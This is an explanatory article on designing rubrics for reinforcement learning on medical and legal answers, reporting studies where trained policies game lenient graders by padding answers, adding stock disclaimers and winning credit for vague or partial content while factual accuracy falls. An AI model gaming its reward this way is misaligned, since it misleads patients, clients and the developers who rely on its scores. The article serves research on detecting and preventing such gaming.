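# Designing rubrics that resist reward gaming when models are trained on medical and legal answers

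## How expert criteria become a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model to answer open-ended questions. For each question, an expert or another model writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A separate language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weights of those criteria make up the answer's score. Training then makes the model being trained, known as the policy, more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. Developers use this method where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, as is usually the case in medicine and law.

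Training raises the rubric score, which is only a proxy for answer quality. A policy's score can therefore keep rising while its answers stay the same or get worse, a problem researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. Most of the controlled evidence on how to prevent it comes from medical questions and from small open models whose answers other models grade. Researchers have studied legal answers much less.

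### Why there is no answer key

A program can grade a math answer by comparing the final number with the right one, and it can grade code by running tests. Medical questions rarely allow this, even when they seem to call for a number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer works through that formula and then recommends about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly risks complications. A program that searched for 780 would reward the risky answer. Searching for 150 instead would still reward a model that had only guessed the number.

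Legal questions pose the same problem. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) uses questions that lawyers drew from their own work, including whether to litigate or arbitrate. A good answer has to identify the right jurisdiction, describe its law correctly, apply that law to the client's facts and state what the facts leave open.

A rubric breaks the judgement of an answer into pieces small enough to check. For the bicarbonate question, it gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the correction is only partial, and fewer for showing the arithmetic, using the patient's data and interpreting the deficit. An answer that recommends the full dose without mentioning the danger loses a point. A developer could instead ask a grader for one overall mark from 1 to 10, or train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of answers. Gunjal and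 colleagues object that preference models learn to reward surface features such as length and formatting, and need a large number of comparisons.

### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the medical collection that appears most often in this research. It contains 5,000 multi-turn conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), and 262 physicians contributed to it over 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). The criteria have weights from −10 to +10. Presence criteria reward an answer for including something, while absence criteria concern what it should avoid, such as an error or needless material. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used a large part of HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, counted 28,962 presence criteria and 12,218 absence criteria, with a median of 12 criteria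 per summary.

Expert time of this kind is expensive, and an industry now sells it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes physicians who grade model answers against rubrics they wrote with colleagues. They work through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. Letting models write the rubrics is cheaper, and *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produced about 110,000 this way. A strong model first drafts criteria while referring to a sample answer, which keeps the criteria tied to the question. The method then merges drafts from several models into one list. Finally, a model studies two very good answers and adds criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones, which keeps strong policies from reaching the maximum score. The set covers five domains, none of which is law. Medical questions make up 27.1% of it and average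 more than 30 criteria each, above the maximum of 25 in the paper's own guidelines.

The main public source for law is PRBench, a benchmark with 500 legal tasks and 600 finance tasks. Its 182 contributors wrote 19,356 criteria, 9,092 of them legal, and everyone who worked on the legal part has a JD or its equivalent abroad. Each legal rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 17. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and independent experts who later reviewed the criteria endorsed 93.9% of them. Akyürek and colleagues used PRBench to grade 20 existing models but trained none, so it offers no evidence about how a policy behaves when it is trained against a legal rubric.

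### One training step

The following example is invented, weights included, and is not clinical guidance. A parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. Suppose that the advice that matters is to have the baby seen at once. The policy has produced two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tells the parent to get urgent assessment now | 3 | met | not met |
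| B. Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | met | met |
| C. Gives advice on fluids | 1 | not met | met |
| D. Lists possible causes | 2 | not met | met |
| E. Includes general advice to consult a professional | 2 | not met | met |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **7** |

Criterion E asks for the sort of line that health websites put at the foot of the page, which the short answer lacks.

In each training step, the policy sees the question but not the rubric. It writes several answers (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, 8 in Li and colleagues'), with some randomness so that they differ. The training grader, whose verdicts become the reward, then marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer. Gunjal and colleagues' medical data average 7.5 criteria per question, so 16 answers need an average of 120 verdicts. The policy works through thousands of questions, which makes cheap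 graders tempting.

The verdicts become one number through a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader judges it met and 0 if not. The short answer gets 0.5 and the long one 0.7. (There are other ways to combine verdicts, some of which would reverse this result.)

What happens next depends on the training algorithm, and most of the work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Older methods train a separate model, the critic, to predict how good an answer ought to be. GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for an answer's advantage:

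$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the two answers about the baby were the whole group, the mean would be 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.1. The long answer would have an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. The update would make the long answer's wording more probable and the short answer's less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing the policy. The standard version of the algorithm also penalises drift from a reference model, but Li and colleagues switched this penalty off. After enough updates, the policy would tend to answer frightened parents by discussing fluids and causes and ending with a line about professionals.

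Only reward differences within the group affect the update, so a criterion that every sampled answer meets, or that every one fails, contributes nothing. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. If no answer in the group recommends urgent assessment, criterion A has no influence on that update, whatever its weight, and the update depends only on the other four criteria.

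Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra influence to questions whose answers get similar scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. With rubrics, this can magnify trivial differences. If two answers differ only in their advice on fluids, and score 0.7 and 0.6, their advantages are again +1 and −1, as large as when the difference was urgent care. A single wrong verdict on a minor criterion can have the same effect. Larger groups reduce the effect but do not remove it.

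### Criteria with negative weight

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench counts a negative criterion as met when the bad behaviour is present, and subtracts its points from the total. PRBench's version divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone. If the invented rubric also had a criterion F, with weight −5, for telling the parent that it is safe to wait until morning, a long answer that would otherwise score 0.7 would drop to (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2 for including that advice. An answer containing only that advice would score −0.5.

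Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward differently, so that an answer earns points for avoiding what it should avoid:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

This score stays between 0 and 1. The long answer with the bad line now gets 7/15 (0.47), the short answer gets 10/15 (0.67), and a blank page gets 5/15 (0.33) because it says nothing harmful. The choice between the two scores makes no difference for GRPO, even though giving credit to a blank page may look like it encourages saying nothing. Within one question, the second score is the first one shifted and rescaled by fixed amounts. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both changes, so the advantages are identical unless someone sets negative scores to zero beforehand.

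It matters more whether the rubric includes penalties at all, and whether the grader can apply them. Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with and without negatively weighted criteria, and it scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without. They attribute the difference to the grader, which judges negative criteria less accurately. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference in a similar comparison (37.2% either way) and suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to penalise. *ConRub-Med* (2026) also omits penalties. It uses positive criteria of equal weight and relies on the grader to distinguish a wrong statement from a missing one. Omitting penalties is a reasonable response to a noisy grader, but they are the part of a rubric that most directly discourages errors and padding. Without them, the positive criteria have to do this.

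### The Rubrics as Rewards recipe

Gunjal and colleagues built a training loop that later studies have copied and varied. They took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, labeling each criterion as essential, important, optional or pitfall. These labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 in a weighted sum, with the pitfalls reworded so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

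In the variant that did best overall, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark instead of using the weighted sum. Training this way gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over a policy trained on a single mark from 1 to 10 with no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially brittle. They also compared sources of rubrics in a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. Policies trained on rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics, 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers, and 23.9% for the plain 1-to-10 mark. So a model's criteria can train a policy about as well as a physician's, provided the model has a good answer to work from.

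These results warrant caution because, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training and also scored the finished models. Although the HealthBench criteria were new to the policy, any habit that wins undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini could have raised both numbers.

### Two ways to score without answering well

A policy can game a reward without intending to, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason they scored well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites older results on misspecified rewards for the claim that optimising hard against a fixed, imperfect measure ends in reward hacking. A rubric combined with a grader is such a measure. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes of reward hacking, both of which they observed in medical training runs.

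One is over-crediting, in which the training grader marks a criterion as met when it is not. Suppose the long answer about the baby ends by suggesting that the parent "contact a doctor if the fever does not settle". A careless grader awards criterion A because the answer mentions a doctor. The answer then scores 10 out of 10 even though it tells the parent to wait. Since the vague sentence scores as high as the urgent one, the reward does not push the policy toward the urgent one. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases in which the required information or action is absent and the grader still scores the criterion highly. To detect over-crediting, Mahmoud and colleagues have a panel of stronger graders mark the same answers against the same rubric. The questions, answers and weights are unchanged, so any gap between the two scores must come from the verdicts.

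The other cause is the rubric itself, which can reward a bad answer even when every verdict is correct. The long answer met the criteria for its 7 out of 10, so a better grader would give it the same score. The rubric gives 3 points for advising urgent assessment and 5 for fluids, causes and a general line about professionals, so an answer can omit the advice that matters most and still outscore one that includes it. The rubric also misses some errors entirely. If the long answer also gave a wrong dose of a fever medicine, it would still score 7, because no criterion mentions doses. Mahmoud and colleagues look for this kind of failure by showing strong judges the answers without any rubric and asking which is better overall. If those judges prefer one answer while equally strong graders using the rubric prefer another, the rubric is more likely to be at fault than the grading.

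## Held-out criteria and independent judging

The training score can rise even when the answers don't improve, so developers test the policy with questions, criteria, a grader or a whole rubric that they kept out of training. Each exposes a different kind of failure.

### What to hold out

| Held out | What the test can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers that only work on the training questions | Habits that win undeserved credit on any question |
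| Criteria | Gains confined to what the training rubric lists | Faults that neither set of criteria mentions |
| Grader | Over-crediting by the training grader | Faults in the rubric, and errors that both graders share |
| Whole rubric | Answers that satisfy the list but are worse overall | Anything the judge overlooks or undervalues |

Holding out questions is the easiest option and reveals the least. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits HealthBench into 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing, but uses GPT-4.1 for both the reward and the final scores. This keeps the comparison between training methods fair, because no method suffers from a change of grader. However, it has the same weakness as Gunjal and colleagues' main comparison, which also used one grader for both.

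Criteria not used in training are a harder test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained medical policies on machine-written rubrics, then scored them on criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench. The trained policies did worse on the clinicians' criteria than the untrained model, even though their ordinary rubric scores had gone up. The measured drop was 8 points with a judge from the training grader's model family and 28 points with an unrelated judge.

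These tests do not change the reward. GRPO computes its advantages from the training grader's verdicts alone, so the policy keeps learning whatever earns good verdicts, however badly it does on the held-out test. The developer can use the test results to choose better among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, or to decide to abandon the run. If every checkpoint has learned the same bad habit, the test exposes it, but the developer has no better model to keep.

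### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI set out to measure over-crediting and bad rubrics separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, and did the same with 19,806 science questions. In each domain, one run took its reward from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, and another from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader that costs much more to run. All other settings were the same.

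The reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel re-graded answers from saved checkpoints using the training grader's instructions, and its verdicts were never used in the reward. The panel's score counted a criterion as met only if all three models judged it met. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority verdict 82.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini was more often too generous than too strict, with 10.3% of its verdicts giving credit that the majority denied and 6.8% denying credit that the majority gave.

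Comparing the two scores directly would mix errors that the grader made from the start with errors that the policy had learned to provoke. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at new credit. Put the criteria of all the test questions in one list, and let $a_j^{(t)}$ be 1 if the training grader credits criterion $j$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. Let $b_j^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion at checkpoint $t$. With $w_j$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is:

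$$E^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,a_j^{(t)}\,b_j^{(t)}}{\sum_j w_j\,a_j^{(t)}}$$

This rate is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects. In the invented question about the baby with a fever, suppose the answer at one checkpoint earns only criterion B, and at the next a careless grader credits all five criteria. The new credits (A, C, D and E) have a total weight of 8. If the panel rejects only A, which has a weight of 3, because "contact a doctor if the fever does not settle" is not urgent advice, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. A criterion that splits the panel does not count as rejected, so the rate will be too low whenever the members who reject it are right.

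On 300 medical test questions, the rate under the weak grader rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. In the science runs, the rate similarly rose from 63% to 75% under the weak grader but stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. In medical runs with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak grader also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

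The starting rate was 39%, although undeserved credits make up only 10.3% of the grader's verdicts, because the untrained model earned only about a quarter of the available weight from the panel. Most verdicts therefore denied credit, and undeserved credits were already a large share of the credits the model received.

The rate can rise because wrong credits become more common or because right ones become rarer, and both seem to have happened. The panel's score for the weak-grader medical run rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. By the panel's measure, training with the weak grader improved the policy overall, but the gains had stopped by the middle of training.

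Results were similar on HealthBench, where the grader was GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member. On 1,000 conversations, the weak-grader policy improved from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, although their published scores give a loss of about 19%. The strong-grader policy reached 31.9 at step 350 and ended at 31.6.

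### How the graders went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations, then wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that advised going to hospital when the criterion also required a warning not to give aspirin. In 34.6%, the grader treated something as stated when the answer had at most implied it, for example by reading "keep a close eye on her" as a list of warning signs. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim that the criterion required.

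Accepting one part of a multi-part requirement was the most common single error, at 32.9% of all cases. The grading instructions had already told the grader to return false if any part was missing, so firmer instructions look like an unpromising fix. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix hardly varied between graders, between domains or over the course of training. (GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements in which it had taken a side.)

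### Judging without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric itself, which better grading cannot fix. Using the three panel models as judges, they compared answers to 500 questions from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Both methods produced a winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those (70%) the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric but the untrained model without it.

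The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column of the table shows how the ratings changed when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison with HealthBench questions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
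| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The effect was much milder on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of questions, excluding ties. The difference probably comes from the questions, since neither the policy nor these judges had seen HealthBench's rubrics. The trained policy's answers were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the original test questions.

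A separate comparison covers all four runs. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The 0.95 here and the 1.02 in the table describe the same medical policy but come from different comparisons. The strong grader cut the decline by more than half in each domain, but the science policy trained with it still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

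The rubric-free judges still had instructions, which favoured short answers. The judges had to rate conciseness and to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The factual rating depended on the number of errors rather than the proportion of wrong claims, so a longer answer with the same accuracy per claim would get a lower mark. Counting errors is defensible for medical advice, where each false statement can do harm. But some of the reversal is due to these instructions, and a prompt that put more weight on thoroughness might have produced a smaller one.

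*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with three random seeds. As an independent check, two judges from different model families compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and pairs without a consistent winner did not count. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of the remaining pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, they disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%.

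In the science disagreement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers even though it detected their padding. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked it a separate question about redundancy, almost none of the trained policy's winning answers passed, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's. Judges that agree on every fact about two answers can therefore rank them in opposite orders, so a developer who relies on rubric-free judging needs to decide beforehand how much length is acceptable for a patient or client.

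### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from what rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of their medical rubrics. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Specific factual statements alone accounted for about half the weight. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the ten facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might be misleading, unfocused or overconfident. A general item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers more errors, but the grader must then verify every claim in the answer without help from the rubric.

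In line with the rubric's weighting, the trained policy met 42.5% of presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while its success on absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a health professional, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a line like that to any answer without any information about the patient. Success on constraints, meaning instructions to leave something out, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

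The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each question's answers across checkpoints and found that those that did better on presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), with more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no relation to performance on these criteria. This is consistent with a policy that makes more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims. Pooling all the questions would have hidden the link with incorrect claims, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors.

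These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the problem to the weighted sum instead. Other work does support the idea that rubric training sacrifices some qualities for others. In chat training, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) found that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total rubric score rose, and that the model's win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard fell after an initial improvement. A developer can look for a decline like the one in conciseness without a second grader, by plotting the training score separately for each type of criterion.

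### When to stop training

The most direct use of a held-out score is to stop training when it peaks, or to return to the checkpoint where it peaked. The training score does not help identify that checkpoint. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or very near the final checkpoint, even in runs where the panel's score had already started to fall.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of early stopping. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader, and had the stronger Claude-4-Sonnet grade validation answers during development. The two graders' scores began to diverge at about step 120, so the team kept the checkpoint from step 100. By then, though, the training grader was already rating the plans as more efficient in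 cost and effort than before, while Claude-4-Sonnet was rating them as less efficient.

Running a panel is expensive, because every criterion at every checkpoint needs three verdicts from frontier models. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, that requires no outside grader. At each checkpoint, the policy writes $K = 10$ answers to each of $n = 300$ questions with the rubric in its prompt. The method then measures how probable the same policy considers each answer $o_{i,j}$ with the rubric in view and without it:

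$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}^{(t)}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j}^{(t)})\right]$$

Here $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average log-probability per token when the policy is given only the question, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the same average when it is also given the rubric. The gap is normally negative because an answer written to fit a rubric is less probable without that rubric. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to cover rubric criteria without being shown them. If the policy starts learning tricks that only work on the grader, its ordinary answers stop getting closer to the ones it would write with the rubric, and the gap stalls or widens again.

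The comparison makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good, at least by the rubric's standards, and they were. Even before training, the medical model earned 0.75 from the panel when given the rubric, compared with 0.25 without it, and its score with the rubric stayed high throughout training.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both climb and then level off will always correlate strongly, so where they peak is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. In medical runs with three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping where the training score was highest.

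However, the gap measures how closely the policy's answers resemble ones written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot detect a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, which a developer would read as a reason to continue training. Yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the policy from that run.

Early stopping also recovers only part of the score lost to a bad reward. On HealthBench, the weak-grader policy scored about 1.5 points higher at step 200 than at step 450, but the strong-grader policy's best score was more than 2.5 points higher still. Stopping at the right time can, however, work about as well as some defences built into training. In *Rubric Dropout*, which randomly removes criteria from the reward, an 8-billion-parameter policy's best held-out medical scores were 30.9 and 31.5 with the defence and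 31.2 without it, so the defence helped only after the peak.

### How far to trust a held-out score

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once because they lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. *MetaRubric* and *ConRub-Med* have the same limitation, while *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) averages its HealthBench results over five seeds. Repeated runs matter most when effects are small. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three medical policies that differed only in their seeds scored 30.8, 33.0 and 31.8 on HealthBench. That 2.2-point range is wider than the 1.5 points that Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader policy lost after its peak, although the loss persisted across five later checkpoints. The evidence for the rise in the exploitation rate is stronger, because the rise is much larger and appeared again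 with two other sizes of policy.

The panel is also made of models, and the evidence for trusting it more than the training graders is weaker than the results suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The strong training grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9), and the weak one was only about four points behind, at 76.3.

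The answers in that test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these graders. Training against a grader favors answers that it misjudges, so a modest weakness on ordinary answers can become a large one. This probably happened here, but no physician checked the disputed verdicts on the trained policy's answers. The evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is similar. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but it was clearly worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

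In some settings, researchers can avoid the problem by using tasks where the true score can be computed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on software access rules, which a program can check exactly, but rewarded it using deliberately degraded checkers. In every repeated run, training with one of these checkers led to a lower true score than training on the exact reward. No exact checker exists for medical or legal advice, but the result shows that gaming is not just an artefact of two models judging answers differently.

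In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach on HealthBench. They added a bonus to a grader's score for a known irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or phrases of blessing, and kept the original score as the reference. Because they knew the flaw, they could identify when gaming began, which ranged from step 68 to step 460 depending on the feature. They also found that gaming can go undetected on a held-out test. The policy that learned to add blessings scored 43.2 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus, but the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, at 10.7 and 10.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model judging Arena-Hard also gives higher scores for some of the same tricks.

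Finally, a held-out test becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to make choices. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each one's held-out score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring checkpoint will appear, on average, almost 1.9 points better than it is. In practice, the checkpoints answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation will be smaller. It grows again each time the developer uses the set to choose a rubric, a grader or a learning rate. Repeated selection also favours any model that happens to exploit the held-out grader's weaknesses, so the developer is slowly optimising against that grader by hand.

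Goel and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet to guide design choices and checkpoint selection, and then as one of the three models on the final jury, so its vote was no longer fully independent. But they saved one test for the end, in which 25 experts compared plans for 100 machine-learning research goals and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgements. The experts also found those plans harder to carry out, and their verdicts agreed only weakly with the model jury's (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Goel and colleagues trained on medical papers, only models graded the resulting plans. They say that a developer training a frontier model would need human experts for checkpoint selection as well, because no stronger model would be available to hold out.

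## Atomic and non-overlapping criteria

Held-out tests reveal gaming only after a policy has learned it. A developer can try to prevent some of it earlier by writing the criteria more carefully. Guides for rubric writers recommend criteria that are atomic, meaning that each covers exactly one checkable thing. They also recommend that criteria be mutually exclusive, so that no two reward the same thing, and collectively exhaustive, so that together they cover everything a good answer needs.

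Each property is meant to prevent a different exploit. Atomic criteria keep a lenient grader from crediting half-met requirements, which accounted for 36% of the undeserved credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. Mutually exclusive criteria stop a policy from earning several rewards for one habit. An exhaustive list should keep a policy from neglecting something important just because no criterion covers it.

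### Splitting a compound criterion

To split a compound criterion, the writer lists every action or claim it asks for and gives each a sentence of its own. The writer then adds any fact that the grader would otherwise have to supply, and divides the original weight among the parts. (If each part kept the full weight, the requirement would count for more than before.)

Suppose the invented rubric about the baby with a fever had a 4-point criterion: "Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently and not to give aspirin." Splitting it gives one criterion for urgent assessment, worth 3 points, and one for the aspirin warning, worth 1.

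An invented legal rubric has a 6-point criterion, "Identifies the limitation period and explains why it has expired." The client wants to sue in 2025 over a contract broken in March 2018, and the law allows six years. The criterion includes neither the period nor the dates, so the grader has to work out the law. It is replaced by three criteria worth 2 points each, which require the answer to state the six-year period, state that it ran from the breach in March 2018, and conclude that it ended in March 2024.

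| Incomplete answer | Lenient grader, compound criterion | Same grader, split criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "Never give a baby aspirin. Call a doctor if the fever lasts." | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| "You have six years to sue for breach of contract, so act quickly." | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The legal answer still earns 2 points for urging the client to pursue a claim that is already too late to file. A strict grader would have given it nothing under the compound criterion. Splitting the criterion removes a possible grading error, but it guarantees credit for the part that is present.

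Whether this is a good trade depends on the grader. Let $s$ be the share of the weight that belongs to the part the answer contains. Let $p$ be the chance that the grader wrongly credits the whole compound criterion, and $q$ the chance that it wrongly credits each missing part after the split. On average, the incomplete answer earns a share $p$ of the weight before the split and $s + (1-s)q$ after it, so splitting lowers its reward only if

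$$p > s + (1-s)q$$

In the legal example, $s$ is one third. If $q$ is 10%, splitting lowers the reward only if the compound criterion fools the grader more than 40% of the time. Splitting therefore helps most with weak graders. It also helps early in training, when there may be no sampled answer that meets the whole compound criterion. That criterion then gives GRPO no training signal, whereas separate parts can still reward a first step.

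### Paying twice for one habit

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and three of them require clear headings, a logical order and easy navigation. All three measure whether the answer is clearly organised, so a policy that learns one formatting habit earns 30% of the reward on every question, as much as it would earn for three separate medical facts. Merging the three leaves eight criteria and reduces the reward for organisation to 12.5%.

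The sodium bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues has a similar overlap. One criterion rewards applying the standard formula, and another rewards showing the same calculation step by step. With the team's training weights, the two are worth 1.7 of 5.3 points, or 32% of the reward, compared with 19% for recommending the safe dose. The second criterion also requires the answer to mention the adjusted dose, so it is compound as well as overlapping. A lenient grader could award all 32% to an answer that stops at the dangerous figure of 780.

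Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a limit on how much overlapping criteria can help. In their simplest case, $m$ criteria have equal weight and each favours the better of two answers by an average amount $\mu$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$, the chance that the total score ranks the worse answer higher satisfies

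$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The second fraction works like a count of independent criteria. Twenty uncorrelated criteria count as 20, but twenty with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3. Adding more criteria with the same correlation can't raise the count above 3.3.

Developers can also weight criteria to limit double counting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led from Google Research, arranged more than 100 yes-or-no health criteria in a tree called RubricsTree. Each branch divides its weight equally among its sub-branches, down to the individual criteria. In the complete tree, adding a fourth criterion about organisation would reduce the weights of the other three and leave the branch's total weight unchanged.

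### What rubric writers are told

Akyürek and colleagues required the lawyers and finance professionals who wrote PRBench to give their criteria all three properties, partly so that a model would not lose points twice for one mistake. Criteria also had to be correct, objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict, and self-contained, so that a grader needed no outside information. The team used an automated check to find violations.

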